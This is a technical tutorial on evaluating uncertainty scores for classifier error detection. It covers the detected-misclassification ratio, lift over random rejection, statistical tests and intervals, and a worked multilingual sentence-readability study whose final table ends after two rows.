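# How to measure whether an uncertainty score catches a model's own errors

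## What does it mean for an uncertainty score to catch a model's errors?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays into "COVID-19" and "normal", card payments into "fraudulent" and "legitimate", or sentences into "simple" and "complex". Every classifier of practical interest makes mistakes, and you can't tell from its overall accuracy which predictions are wrong. An uncertainty score is meant to help identify them. It is a number given with each prediction, and it is higher when the model is less sure. Users can then withhold the most uncertain predictions or pass those cases to a person, which researchers call rejection, abstention or referral.

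A direct way to check an uncertainty score is to measure the fraction of rejected predictions that were wrong. This fraction is the detected-misclassification ratio, or D. If a model is wrong on 10% of all cases, a D of 50% means the score is finding errors, while a D of 10% means it does no better than picking cases at random. The name is not standard. The literature uses several others, and some are easy to mistake for the name of a different quantity.

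### From a score to a rejection

Most current classifiers are neural networks whose last step, the softmax, turns raw outputs into one probability per category. The prediction is the category with the highest probability. Two uncertainty scores come almost free with these numbers, and Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, used both to flag errors in judging how difficult a sentence is to read. Writing p_c for the probability of category c, the scores are:

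- top-class uncertainty: 1 − max p_c
- entropy: −Σ p_c log p_c, which is high when the probability is spread over many categories

With two categories, top-class uncertainty and entropy always put cases in the same order, since both rise as the top probability falls towards one half. With three or more, the orders can differ. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 give a top-class uncertainty of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.74 (in natural logarithms). Probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 give a lower top-class uncertainty, 0.45, but a higher entropy, 1.00. A user who can reject only one of these cases would reject the first based on top-class uncertainty and the second based on entropy.

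Other scores take more computation. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output changes. An ensemble trains several networks and measures where they disagree. Another method measures how far an input lies from the training data. At a given rejection rate, D works the same way for all of these scores, because only the order in which they rank the cases matters.

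A score can therefore have misleading values and still be good at finding errors. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports the average top-class probability on wrong predictions to show that it is misleading when viewed in isolation, but still uses the same probability to separate wrong predictions from right ones. *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for chest X-rays. All three methods it tested gave overconfident probabilities, yet entropy was higher on the wrong predictions than on the right ones. This second result is thin evidence because the test set had only about 130 images, which at the reported accuracy of roughly 94% leaves about eight errors to find.

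Using a score to reject cases requires a threshold. Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2024), in *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*, describe a typical arrangement. Their model outlines a throat tumour on a scan and computes one uncertainty value for the patient. If that value exceeds a predetermined threshold, a medical expert inspects the outline and corrects it where necessary. Users can instead choose a share of cases to reject, say the most uncertain 5%, and set the threshold at whatever value rejects that share. The software package `reject` supports both methods. Choosing the share is usually better for comparing scores, since a threshold of 0.5 on one score has no equivalent on another. The rejection rate, r, is the fraction of all cases that users reject.

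D also requires each prediction to be judged right or wrong. In classification, a prediction is right if it matches the reference label. The quality of a tumour outline varies by degree, so the evaluator has to decide how poor an outline must be to count as an error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) expresses this threshold as a tolerance, which is usually zero for classification and greater than zero when a model predicts a quantity.

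### Right or wrong, kept or rejected

Take 1,000 cases, of which the model gets 100 wrong, and sort them from most to least uncertain. The 10 most uncertain cases contain 6 of the errors, the top 50 contain 25, the top 200 contain 60 and the top 500 contain 85. If the user rejects the top 50, the cases fall into four cells:

| | Rejected | Kept | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model wrong | p = 25 | s = 75 | 100 |
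| Model right | q = 25 | t = 875 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | n = 1,000 |

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, divide the cases in the same way. All the quantities that matter here are ratios of these counts:

- rejection rate: r = (p + q)/n = 50/1,000 = 5%
- base error rate, the error rate with no rejection at all: e = (p + s)/n = 100/1,000 = 10%
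- detected-misclassification ratio: D = p/(p + q) = 25/50 = 50%
- error capture rate, the fraction of all the errors that fall among the rejected cases: p/(p + s) = 25/100 = 25%
- retained accuracy, the accuracy on the cases the user keeps: t/(s + t) = 875/950 = 92.1%

The 75 cases in cell s are silent failures, wrong predictions that reach the user without a warning. Asgharnezhad and colleagues call this the worst of the four outcomes. A reviewer who checks the 25 cases in cell q spends time on them and finds no mistakes.

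The ratios hang together. The product rD equals p/n, the share of all cases that are both wrong and rejected. Dividing by e gives the error capture rate, rD/e. Subtracting rD from e gives the share of all cases that are silent failures, so retained accuracy is 1 − (e − rD)/(1 − r). Anyone who has r, e and D can therefore work out the other two. Here is the same example at four rejection rates:

| Cases rejected | r | Errors among them | D | Error capture rate | Silent failures | Retained accuracy |
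| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 6 | 60% | 6% | 94 | 90.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 25 | 50% | 25% | 75 | 92.1% |
| 200 | 20% | 60 | 30% | 60% | 40 | 95.0% |
| 500 | 50% | 85 | 17% | 85% | 15 | 97.0% |

Random rejection would put D at about 10%, the base error rate, in every row.

From the top of the table to the bottom, D falls and error capture rises. Either measure is easy to make look good by itself. Rejecting a single case that happens to be wrong gives a D of 100% but leaves 99 silent failures. If all 1,000 cases are rejected, error capture reaches 100%, but D drops to 10%, the overall error rate. A value of D therefore means little without its rejection rate.

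The measures also differ in the labels they need. Computing D requires right answers only for the rejected cases, and if a person reviews those cases anyway, the review may supply them. Error capture and retained accuracy also require right answers for the kept cases, which nobody checks in everyday use. But D also requires the model's own prediction on every rejected case. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems in which a separate filter rejects an input before the classifier sees it. To compute D for such a system, the evaluator has to run the classifier on the rejected inputs too.

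### From Chow's rule to error detection

The reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer, is much older than deep learning. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) credits it to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's rule, a classifier gives no answer when its top probability is below a cut-off calculated from the penalties for an error and for a rejection. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which for real models they are not. Nadeem and colleagues instead plotted accuracy on the retained predictions against the rejection rate, which they varied in 500 steps from 0% to 100%. Their main finding was that the best classifier can change once rejection is allowed. On one synthetic dataset, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate and a random forest about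 85% with no rejection, but the random forest was ahead at a rejection rate of 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses the same kind of curve to check that a score is informative, on the reasoning that random scores would leave the curve nearly flat.

An accuracy-rejection curve describes the cases that the user keeps. Hendrycks and Gimpel helped establish the opposite view for neural networks, which focuses on the wrong predictions and uses a low top-class probability to detect them. Their paper also set the standard comparison for detecting inputs unlike the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described top-class probability as a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass" on that task. D is the precision of error detection, meaning the share of flagged predictions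 that are wrong. Error capture is its recall, meaning the share of wrong predictions that the score flags.

### Names for D, and how they go wrong

The names vary by field:

- In medical imaging, Asgharnezhad and colleagues call the four-cell table an "uncertainty confusion matrix". D is their "uncertainty precision", and error capture is their "uncertainty sensitivity" or "uncertainty recall". *Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection Using Deep Learning* (2021) carries the same terms over to payments.
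- In reject-option research, Hendrickx and colleagues write of the fraction of mispredicted examples in the rejected subset. They mention it as an ingredient of "rejection quality", a measure from Condessa and colleagues that is related to D but has a different formula.
- In text classification, Khallaf and Sharoff report "the percentage of rejected incorrect predictions".

The text-classification phrase has two readings. It could mean the percentage of rejected predictions that were incorrect, which is D, or the percentage of incorrect predictions that the system rejected, which is error capture. The numbers settle it. For English sentences the best scores reach about 60% at a rejection rate of 1%, 39% at 10% and 33% at 15%. For any one score, error capture can only rise or stay level as a user rejects more cases, and these figures fall. The size of the first figure points the same way.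 Going by its recall on each class, the English classifier gets about 11% of sentences wrong, so the most uncertain 1% of sentences could hold at most about a tenth of the errors. The phrase has to mean D. (The 60% is also very noisy, since 1% of a test fold is only three or four sentences.)

*Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022), a review of 130 medical-imaging papers, contains a worse confusion. Its table labels predictions that are wrong and uncertain as TP, for true positive, as one would expect. But it reverses the other two usual labels, using FP for predictions that are wrong but certain and FN for those that are right but uncertain. This is presumably a slip, but *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (2023) contains the same labels. With those counts, the textbook formula for precision, TP/(TP + FP), gives the error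 capture rate, and the textbook formula for recall gives D. In the 1,000-case example with 50 rejections, "precision" would be 25% when D is 50%.

Two other terms need care. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) counts "incorrectly rejected" files, meaning rejected files that the model had classified correctly. *MADE* (2026), a benchmark of reports on faulty medical devices, uses a "prediction rejection rate" that summarises performance over a whole range of rejection rates. It is an area measure, so it is neither r nor D. The safest way to interpret a published figure is to check how it was calculated rather than rely on its name.

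### The target is the model's own errors

A high uncertainty score can have several causes, and not all of them accompany a wrong answer. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and category, either because the categories overlap or because the model is too simple to separate them. Novelty rejection covers inputs that are too unlike the training data. Ambiguity and novelty are both good reasons to expect mistakes, but a model may still classify a strange image correctly, and rejecting that image adds to q and lowers D. The model may also misclassify an ordinary image.

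Khallaf and Sharoff's results show that an input can be unusual without the model getting it wrong. One of their scores, the local outlier factor, is high for inputs in a sparse neighbourhood of the training data. On English sentences, at a rejection rate of 15%, it had a D of about 15%, not far above the base error rate of about 11%. Entropy had a D of about 32% at the same rate. Another of their scores, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input lies from the centre of the nearest category in the network's internal representation, and it did about as well as entropy. Distance from the training data can therefore help find errors, but how well it does so depends on how it is measured.

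Identifying inputs that people find hard is also different from catching the model's errors. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) studied texts whose human annotators disagreed on a label, and compared the model's uncertainty with its success at predicting the majority label. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, mean uncertainty was 0.170 for wrong predictions and 0.049 for right ones, though a small number of errors had uncertainty near zero. But among texts that the majority had put in the positive class, mean uncertainty was almost the same for right predictions (0.140) and wrong ones (0.141). Both of those groups split into a low and a high cluster, so the means hide some detail.

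The remaining case is an input with no right answer, such as a photograph of a bird given to a classifier that knows only breeds of dog. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2025) included images of this general kind in its tests, where they made up 40% of the 1,000 images in each run. It plotted the accuracy of the kept images and the share of foreign images among them in separate graphs. Keeping the two apart is wise because combining them can hide the errors a score misses. Suppose someone adds 200 bird photographs to the 1,000-case example, counts every prediction on them as an error, and uses a score that ranks all 200 at the top. Rejecting 200 cases then gives a D of 100%, but all 100 of the model's original errors remain among the kept cases.

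## How much must a score beat random rejection?

An uncertainty score unrelated to a model's errors still gives a D of about e, the base error rate, because some of the cases it ranks highest will be wrong by chance. The first baseline for D is therefore random rejection, and comparing against it requires knowing how much D can vary by chance.

### Rejecting cases by lot

Suppose a model gets K of the N cases in a test set wrong, and a user rejects m cases at random. Each case has an m/N chance of being rejected, so the user rejects Km/N errors on average. Dividing by m gives the expected fraction of rejected cases that are errors, K/N, which is the base error rate e. Since this fraction doesn't depend on m, the random-rejection baseline is e at every rejection rate.

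The random baseline is commonly drawn in two ways. The first is an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the retained predictions. Under random rejection, the error rate among rejected predictions, D, equals the base error rate, e, on average, so retained accuracy stays near 1 − e and the curve is nearly flat. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) instead plots the errors left when every rejected prediction is replaced with the right answer. If a fraction r of predictions is rejected, the remaining errors are e − rD of all cases, so random rejection gives e(1 − r), a straight line from the base error rate down to zero.

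A single lottery will usually miss the average. The number of errors among m cases drawn without replacement follows the hypergeometric distribution, which gives D a variance of

Var(D) = [e(1 − e)/m] × [(N − m)/(N − 1)]

The first factor is the ordinary variance of a proportion measured on m cases. The second reduces that variance because the rejected cases are drawn without replacement from a finite test set. If the user rejects every case, D is exactly e. In the 1,000-case example with 100 errors, rejecting 50 cases at random gives an average D of 10%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The score in that example had a D of 50%, almost ten standard deviations higher.

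Some scores do worse than random rejection. de Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk (2026), in *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching*, tested scores for a model that generates engineering designs, such as airfoils, to meet a performance target. They generated designs for 1,000 targets and rejected the most uncertain 20%. Rejecting by one of their own scores lowered the mean error of the remaining designs by 8–27%, depending on the dataset. Rejecting by the variance across an ensemble of five models raised it on high-dimensional problems. These errors vary by degree, so D doesn't apply directly, but this rise means that the rejected designs had lower error than average. In classification, this corresponds to a D below e. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* calls such uncertainty estimates "perverse".

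A more common failure is to do no better than random rejection. Yildirim, Ozer and Davulcu (2019), in *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification*, ran two-category classifiers 100 times with dropout on ten public datasets and rejected up to 10–25% of cases. Rejecting the cases whose outputs varied most between runs beat random rejection. Rejecting those whose average output was closest to 0.5 did about as well as random rejection. The second result is surprising because this score amounts to an averaged top-class probability. But it is weak evidence against that score in general, because the datasets had only 208 to 2,584 cases and the experiment divided each dataset into four parts.

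### Lift, excess and the ceiling

Lift is the error rate among rejected cases, D, divided by the base error rate, e, so a lift of 1 means the score does no better than random rejection. Lift also equals the share of all errors captured divided by the share of cases rejected, r, so a score that captures 25% of the errors by rejecting 5% of the cases has a lift of 5. The excess, D − e, in percentage points, is the number of extra errors a reviewer finds per 100 rejected cases compared with random rejection. Both are worth reporting because lift can be large when the excess is small. With a base error rate of 0.1%, a D of 1% gives a lift of 10, but the excess is only 0.9 points and 99 of every 100 rejected predictions are right.

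Even a perfect score has a maximum lift. Oracle rejection puts every error ahead of every correct prediction, so m rejected cases contain either m errors or all K of them, whichever is smaller. Dividing by m gives the ceiling on D, and dividing again by e gives the ceiling on lift:

- D ≤ min(1, e/r)
- lift ≤ min(1/e, 1/r)

Here is the 1,000-case example again, with 95% intervals for D by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions:

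| Cases rejected | D | 95% interval for D | Random rejection: mean and standard deviation | Lift | Highest possible lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% | 31–83% | 10%, 9.4 points | 6.0 | 10 |
| 50 | 50% | 37–63% | 10%, 4.1 points | 5.0 | 10 |
| 200 | 30% | 24–37% | 10%, 1.9 points | 3.0 | 5 |
| 500 | 17% | 14–21% | 10%, 0.9 points | 1.7 | 2 |

When the user rejects half the cases, no score can achieve a lift above 2, so a lift of 1.7 is close to the maximum, even though it is well below 6. The D of 17% is also more than seven standard deviations above chance, while the D of 60% is only about five above because it is based on just ten cases.

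### The same ratio in drug screening

Drug researchers call lift the "enrichment factor." In virtual screening, a program ranks a large collection of compounds by how likely they are to bind to a protein, and a laboratory tests only those near the top. The enrichment factor is the fraction of active compounds in the top group divided by the fraction in the whole collection. *Acute Myeloid Leukemia(AML) proteins for in silico drug design using pharmacophore modeling* applies this formula to the top 3% of a ranking. If we count wrong predictions instead of active compounds, the formula is D/e. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, treat the enrichment factor and lift as the same measure and mention that marketers use it to evaluate campaigns.

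*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* (Nicholls, 2014) gives the maximum enrichment as min(1/fraction tested, 1 + R), where R is the number of inactive compounds per active one. The second term is the ceiling above, since 1 + R is one divided by the fraction of actives. With 10 actives and 40 inactives, testing the top 10% means testing five compounds. Even if all five are active, the enrichment is 5, not the 10 that the first term would allow. Nicholls considers this a flaw, because a measure of a method shouldn't depend on an arbitrary feature of the test set, and proposes dividing the fraction of actives found by the fraction of inactives found instead. In the 1,000-case example with 50 rejections, this gives 25% of the errors over 2.8% of the correct predictions, or 9. This ratio avoids the ceiling at 1/e, but it is less relevant to a reviewer, whose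 budget has to cover every rejected case.

*ES-Screen* handles the ceiling differently, dividing the hits found by the maximum possible at that cutoff. The example would score 50% at a rejection rate of 5% and 85% at a rate of 50%. However, random rejection no longer has a constant score. It scores e or r, whichever is larger, so it already gets 50% at a rejection rate of 50%. Subtracting the baseline e from the numerator and denominator gives (D − e)/(D_max − e), where D_max is the ceiling on D. Random rejection then always scores zero, and the example scores 44% and 70%.

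The effect of the ceiling depends on the test set. Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024), in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, estimate that a virtual screen needs an enrichment of around 1,000 to match large-scale laboratory screening. But a standard benchmark, DUD-E, averages 61 presumed inactives per active, so the old formula can't give a value close to 1,000 on it. They instead divide the fraction of actives above a cutoff by the fraction of randomly chosen compounds above the same cutoff. For one neural network, the median enrichment in the top 1% was 21 under the old formula and 23 under the new one, but in the top 0.1% it was 42 under the old formula and 77 under the new one.

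Error detection usually has a much lower ceiling than drug screening, since most models are wrong more often than one time in 62. A model that is wrong on half its cases cannot have a lift above 2. Because lift is the error capture rate divided by r, someone with a representative sample of known errors could estimate it using a batch of new, unlabelled cases. Calculating D would still require e.

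### A measuring procedure

1. **Freeze the model.** All the scores have to rank the same predictions. Ensembles need particular care here: Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, cite work suggesting that ensembles mainly improve the predictions rather than the uncertainty estimates. If one score comes with its own ensemble predictions, then e changes along with the score.
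2. **Fix the rejection rate or the threshold on separate data.** Yildirim and colleagues used one set of cases to train the network, another to tune it, a third to set the rejection rules and a fourth to test them.
3. **Rank the test cases and break ties at random.** Many predictions can share the same score, for example when the computer rounds their top probability to 1. If the file lists one category first, a sort that keeps the file order can raise or lower D for no good reason. It's better still to repeat the random tie-breaking and average the results.
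4. **Reject the cases and count the errors.** Report m, e, D, lift and the ceiling.
5. **Test D against random rejection.** The exact test adds up the hypergeometric probabilities of getting at least as many errors by lot. This is Fisher's exact test, in its one-sided form, on the four-cell table.
6. **Give an interval for D.** Wilson's method works reasonably well even with few cases.

In the example with 50 rejections, random rejection finds at least nine errors 5.3% of the time and at least ten errors 2.1% of the time. Ten errors, a D of 20%, is therefore the smallest result that passes a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. Random rejection would find 25 errors, as the score did, less than once in a trillion draws. With only ten cases rejected, it would find six errors about once in 7,700 draws. Ten cases can therefore be enough to show that a score beats chance, even though they give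 only a very imprecise estimate of D.

A one-sided test fits the question "Is this score better than random?" Nicholls notes, in the context of drug screening, that asking whether one quantity is larger than another involves only one tail of the distribution. An evaluator who also wants to detect scores that do worse than random should use a two-sided test.

Wilson's method treats the number of errors as binomial, like heads in m tosses of a biased coin. This is right if the cutoff comes from separate data, but Ash and Hughes-Oliver point out that it is not quite right if the evaluator takes the cutoff from the test cases, because the cutoff is then an estimate too. The difference is often small for D. In the example with 50 rejections, if about 35% of the cases near the cutoff are errors, the standard error rises from 7.1 points to 7.4. Related cases are a bigger problem, because ten scans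 of one patient may all be wrong for the same reason and so carry less information than ten scans of different patients. When cases are related in this way, the evaluator should resample whole patients to get the interval.

### How many rejected cases are enough?

Suppose the base error rate is 10% and the score's true D is 20%. The evaluator wants a one-sided test at the 5% level with at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A normal approximation gives the number of rejected cases as

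m ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 5% and 80%. Exact binomial probabilities raise the required number of rejected predictions slightly, to 78. The score then counts as better than random if at least 13 of those 78 are wrong. A score no better than random would pass this test 4.5% of the time, and one with a true D of 20% would pass 81% of the time. With only 50 rejected predictions, the second score would pass about 56% of the time.

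The number of rejected cases, rather than the size of the test set, determines how reliably a score can be distinguished from random rejection. Rejecting 78 cases takes a test set of 1,560 at a rejection rate of 5%, and 7,800 at a rate of 1%. The number of rejected cases needed depends heavily on how far D is above the baseline. Eight are enough to tell a D of 50% from a baseline of 10%, but telling 15% from 10% takes roughly 250. I expect many published comparisons at a 1% rejection rate to have too few rejected cases.

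### Comparing two scores on the same cases

Two scores that rank the same predictions tend to find many of the same errors, so separate intervals for each are a poor way to compare them. A paired bootstrap handles the overlap:

1. Draw N cases from the test set with replacement, keeping each case's two scores and its right-or-wrong label together.
2. Rank the drawn cases by each score, reject the same share under both, and record the difference in D.
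3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate interval for the true difference.

Suppose one score catches 25 errors in 50 rejections and another catches 18. McNemar's exact test compares them using only the errors that one score catches and the other misses. If the first score catches all 18 of the second's errors plus 7 more, the two-sided p-value is 0.016. If they share only 10 errors, the first catches 15 that the second misses, the second catches 8 that the first misses, and the p-value is 0.21. Each score's D is the same in both cases.

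Ash and Hughes-Oliver show how much pairing can matter in real data. They compared a docking program with a consensus of two programs on a collection containing 85 active compounds. After 321 compounds had been tested, the consensus had found 5.9 percentage points more of the actives. Treating the two rankings as independent gave a standard error of 6.1 points and a p-value of 0.33. Their paired method reduced these to 2.5 points and 0.021, although the p-value rose to 0.062 after they corrected for nine comparisons. They judged the uncertainty too great for any reliable conclusion when only three compounds had been tested. In their simulations, McNemar's test detected fewer real differences than their method, which also accounts for the cutoff being estimated. The bootstrap accounts for this too, because it sets a new cutoff in every resample.

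### Choosing the best rate afterwards

An evaluator who computes D at every rejection rate and reports the highest value will often get a high number from a worthless score. The ballot theorem, a result about running counts in random sequences, gives the exact probability that a worthless score's D reaches a level d at some rejection rate. That probability is e/d, provided that d is at least e and 1/d is a whole number. With a base error rate e of 10%, D reaches 20% at some rejection rate half the time, and 50% a fifth of the time. The formula is easy to check at d = 100%, because D reaches 100% if the most uncertain prediction is wrong, which happens 10% of the time.

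Many of these false peaks occur when very few cases have been rejected. Brocidiacono and colleagues nevertheless propose reporting the maximum of their enrichment measure, because they assume that true enrichment keeps growing as the selection narrows. On their new benchmark, the highest value reached by any of three common screening programs was 50, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 100. They recommend treating the lower end of the interval as the informative figure. This is sensible, but an ordinary interval doesn't account for the peak having been chosen because it was the highest value.

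Fixing the rate in advance avoids the problem. If the evaluator wants to search, a permutation test can include the search. The evaluator shuffles the scores among the cases, finds the highest lift over the same range of rates, and repeats this many times to see how often shuffled scores match or beat the real ones. Ash and Hughes-Oliver also provide confidence bands that cover a whole range of rates at once.

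Trying many scores creates the same difficulty. If 20 worthless scores gave independent results, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed a 5% test. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. *An iterative compound screening contest method for identifying target protein inhibitors* used it to compare competing groups' hit rates with the overall rate of 10 hits in 1,991 compounds. The p-value was 0.00004 for the group with seven hits, 0.2 for the group with two, and 0.6 for the group with one. The overall rate included the winner's own hits, which made the test harder to pass.

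### Baselines stronger than chance

Random rejection is a low bar for a score that takes extra computation. The natural next comparison is top-class probability. In Khallaf and Sharoff's English test, top-class probability had a D of about 37% at a rejection rate of 10%. The best score had a D of 39% but required 20 extra runs of the network per prediction, and the gap was well within the variation between test folds. Zhou and colleagues list several other scores that need only one run, including entropy and the margin between the two highest probabilities. A new score should beat the best of these single-run scores in a paired comparison, and the evaluator should pick that best one on separate data.

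Another baseline uses only the predicted category. The same English classifier was wrong on about 20% of the sentences it labelled "complex" and 7% of those it labelled "simple". Rejecting "complex" predictions at random would give a D of about 20%, nearly twice the base error rate, without any information about which individual sentences were doubtful. To test whether a score adds such information, the evaluator can run the lottery within each predicted category, drawing as many cases from each as the score rejected. If the score's D is no higher than the average D from these lotteries, its lift comes from the choice of category alone.

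## How does the ratio change as more cases are rejected?

The D of a useful score usually falls as the rejection rate rises. In the 1,000-case example, it falls from 60% when the user rejects 10 cases to 17% when the user rejects 500, while error capture rises from 6% to 85%. D falls because the user is rejecting cases further down the ranking, where errors are rarer, not because the score has got worse. Whether D falls, and how fast, depends on how often the model is wrong at each position in the ranking.

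### D is a running average

The local error rate, q(r), is the error rate among cases at one position in the uncertainty ranking, where r is the fraction of cases ranked above that position. (This q is a rate, unlike the count q in the four-cell table.) A test set has only one case at each position, so in practice q(r) is the error rate in a band of neighbouring cases.

Adding up the local error rate from the top of the ranking down to r gives the share of all cases that are both rejected and wrong, which is rD:

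rD(r) = ∫₀ʳ q(u) du

Differentiating both sides gives D(r) + rD′(r) = q(r), so the slope of the curve is

D′(r) = (q(r) − D(r))/r

D falls when the next cases rejected are wrong less often than those already rejected, and rises when they are wrong more often. Once the user has rejected every case, D is the error rate over the whole test set, so it equals e however good or bad the score is.

After m cases have been rejected, rejecting one more changes D by (x − D)/(m + 1), where x is 1 if the model's prediction for that case is wrong and 0 if it is right. After 10 rejections with 6 errors, rejecting one more correct prediction lowers D from 60% to 54.5%. After 200 rejections with 60 errors, it lowers D from 30% to 29.9%. Plots of D are therefore jagged at the left, where few cases have been rejected, and smooth at the right, and the jagged part means very little.

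Here is the 1,000-case example divided into bands:

| Position in the ranking | Errors in the band | Local error rate | D after the band | Error capture after the band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 60% | 6% |
| 11–50 | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 51–200 | 35 of 150 | 23.3% | 30% | 60% |
| 201–500 | 25 of 300 | 8.3% | 17% | 85% |
| 501–1,000 | 15 of 500 | 3% | 10% | 100% |

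The fourth band shows how a running average can mislead. At a rejection rate of 50%, D is 17%, well above the random-rejection baseline of 10%. But only 8.3% of the last 300 cases rejected were wrong, which is fewer than random rejection would find. D remains above the baseline because it includes the errors near the top of the ranking. After 200 cases, the user had caught 40 more errors than random rejection would (60 instead of 20), but after 500 this surplus had fallen to 35 (85 instead of 50). The surplus is largest where the local error rate drops to e.

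Error capture is rD/e, so its slope is q/e, and it flattens as errors become rare.

Published results rarely include local error rates, but readers can calculate them from the values of D at two rejection rates. When the rejection rate rises from r₁ to r₂, the error rate among the newly rejected cases is (r₂D₂ − r₁D₁)/(r₂ − r₁). If D is 50% at a rejection rate of 5% and 30% at a rejection rate of 20%, this gives 23.3%, as in the table.

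### Other shapes

If the local error rate falls steadily down the ranking, D falls as more cases are rejected. But some curves start low because the most uncertain cases are odd inputs that the model classifies correctly. Suppose 20 of the correct predictions in the bottom half of the example's ranking were for blurred images, and a different score moved all 20 to the top. D would be zero at a rejection rate of 1%, about 31% instead of 50% at a rate of 5%, and about 28% instead of 30% at a rate of 20%. A small group of strange inputs can make a score useless for a user who rejects very few cases but make little difference to one who rejects many. If a curve starts low, the evaluator should look at the top cases by hand, since a simple filter might catch them.

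On average, random rejection gives a flat line at e. A flat line well above e means that the score picks out a group of doubtful cases but its ranking within that group carries no information, so a user could reject any part of the group with the same result.

A curve can also run below e, which means that the predictions left after rejection are less accurate on average than the full set. Such a curve must eventually rise to e at the right-hand end, and it may exceed e on the way if the errors are concentrated in the middle of the ranking.

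In a task with two categories, D also has a natural level of 50%. A model that gives both categories a probability of 0.5 will be wrong about half the time if its probabilities are accurate. If they were accurate for every case, D could exceed 50% only by chance. If D is clearly above 50% on a large sample, the user could improve the rejected predictions by switching each one to the other category.

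The curves of two scores can cross. If both scores rank the same predictions, they have the same r and e at any one rejection rate, so the score with the higher D also has the higher error capture and retained accuracy. A crossing therefore reflects a real change in which score is better. If the first score has the higher D at 5% and the second has the higher D at 15%, the second must have captured more errors between those two rates. The curves also have to meet at the right-hand end, so a large difference at a low rate shrinks as the user rejects more.

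### Ten scores in five languages

Khallaf and Sharoff measured D at rejection rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15%. They chose low rates because they consider it impractical to withhold a large share of predictions. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a fairly small language model, to classify sentences as simple or complex. The sentences came from ReadMe++, a collection graded on the European scale for language learners. Grades up to B1 counted as simple, and C1 and C2 as complex. The data covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian, with between 965 sentences (Hindi) and 1,744 (English) per language. The study used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, or folds, and tests each part with a model trained on the other four.

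The ten uncertainty scores were of four kinds:

- Top-class uncertainty and entropy, each calculated once from a single run of the network and once from the average of 20 runs with dropout.
- Two measures of how much the 20 runs disagreed. One was the variance of their probabilities. The other, BALD, was the entropy of the average probabilities minus the average entropy of the runs.
- Three measures of how unusual a sentence's internal representation was: the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and the isolation forest, which counts how few random splits of the data it takes to separate a sentence from the rest.
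- A hybrid that combined the ranks from the Mahalanobis distance and top-class uncertainty.

Entropy duplicates top-class uncertainty here because there are only two categories, so the ten scores amount to about eight different rankings.

The study also reported how much rejection changed macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. The F1 score for "complex" combines the share of sentences the model labels "complex" that really are complex with the share of complex sentences that it finds. In macro-F1, a rare category counts as much as a common one.

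The English results for top-class uncertainty have the usual falling shape. The middle two columns below follow from the reported values of D and a base error rate of about 10.6%:

| Rejection rate | D | Error rate among newly rejected sentences | Error capture | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 55.0% | 55% | 5% | +0.5 |
| 5% | 43.8% | 41% | 21% | +1.9 |
| 10% | 37.4% | 31% | 35% | +3.2 |
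| 15% | 32.5% | 23% | 46% | +4.3 |

D fell by 22 points over the table. But in the last step measured, as the rejection rate rose from 10% to 15%, the newly rejected sentences were still wrong about twice as often as the average sentence.

The Arabic results show how unreliable the figures at 1% are. An Arabic fold has about 260 sentences, so 1% is two or three sentences. The reported percentages fit three rejections per fold, or 15 in all. Top-class uncertainty had a D of 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 29.8 points between folds. This corresponds to 5 errors in 15 rejections, with none in two folds, one in another and two in each of the other two. If the true D were one third, chance would give a standard deviation of about 27 points with three rejections per fold, so the large spread isn't evidence about the model or the language. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 errors in 15 rejections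 is 15% to 58%.

Here is D for four of the scores on Arabic:

| Score | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-class uncertainty | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.2% | 38.4% |
| Top-class uncertainty, averaged over 20 runs | 53.3% | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.4% |
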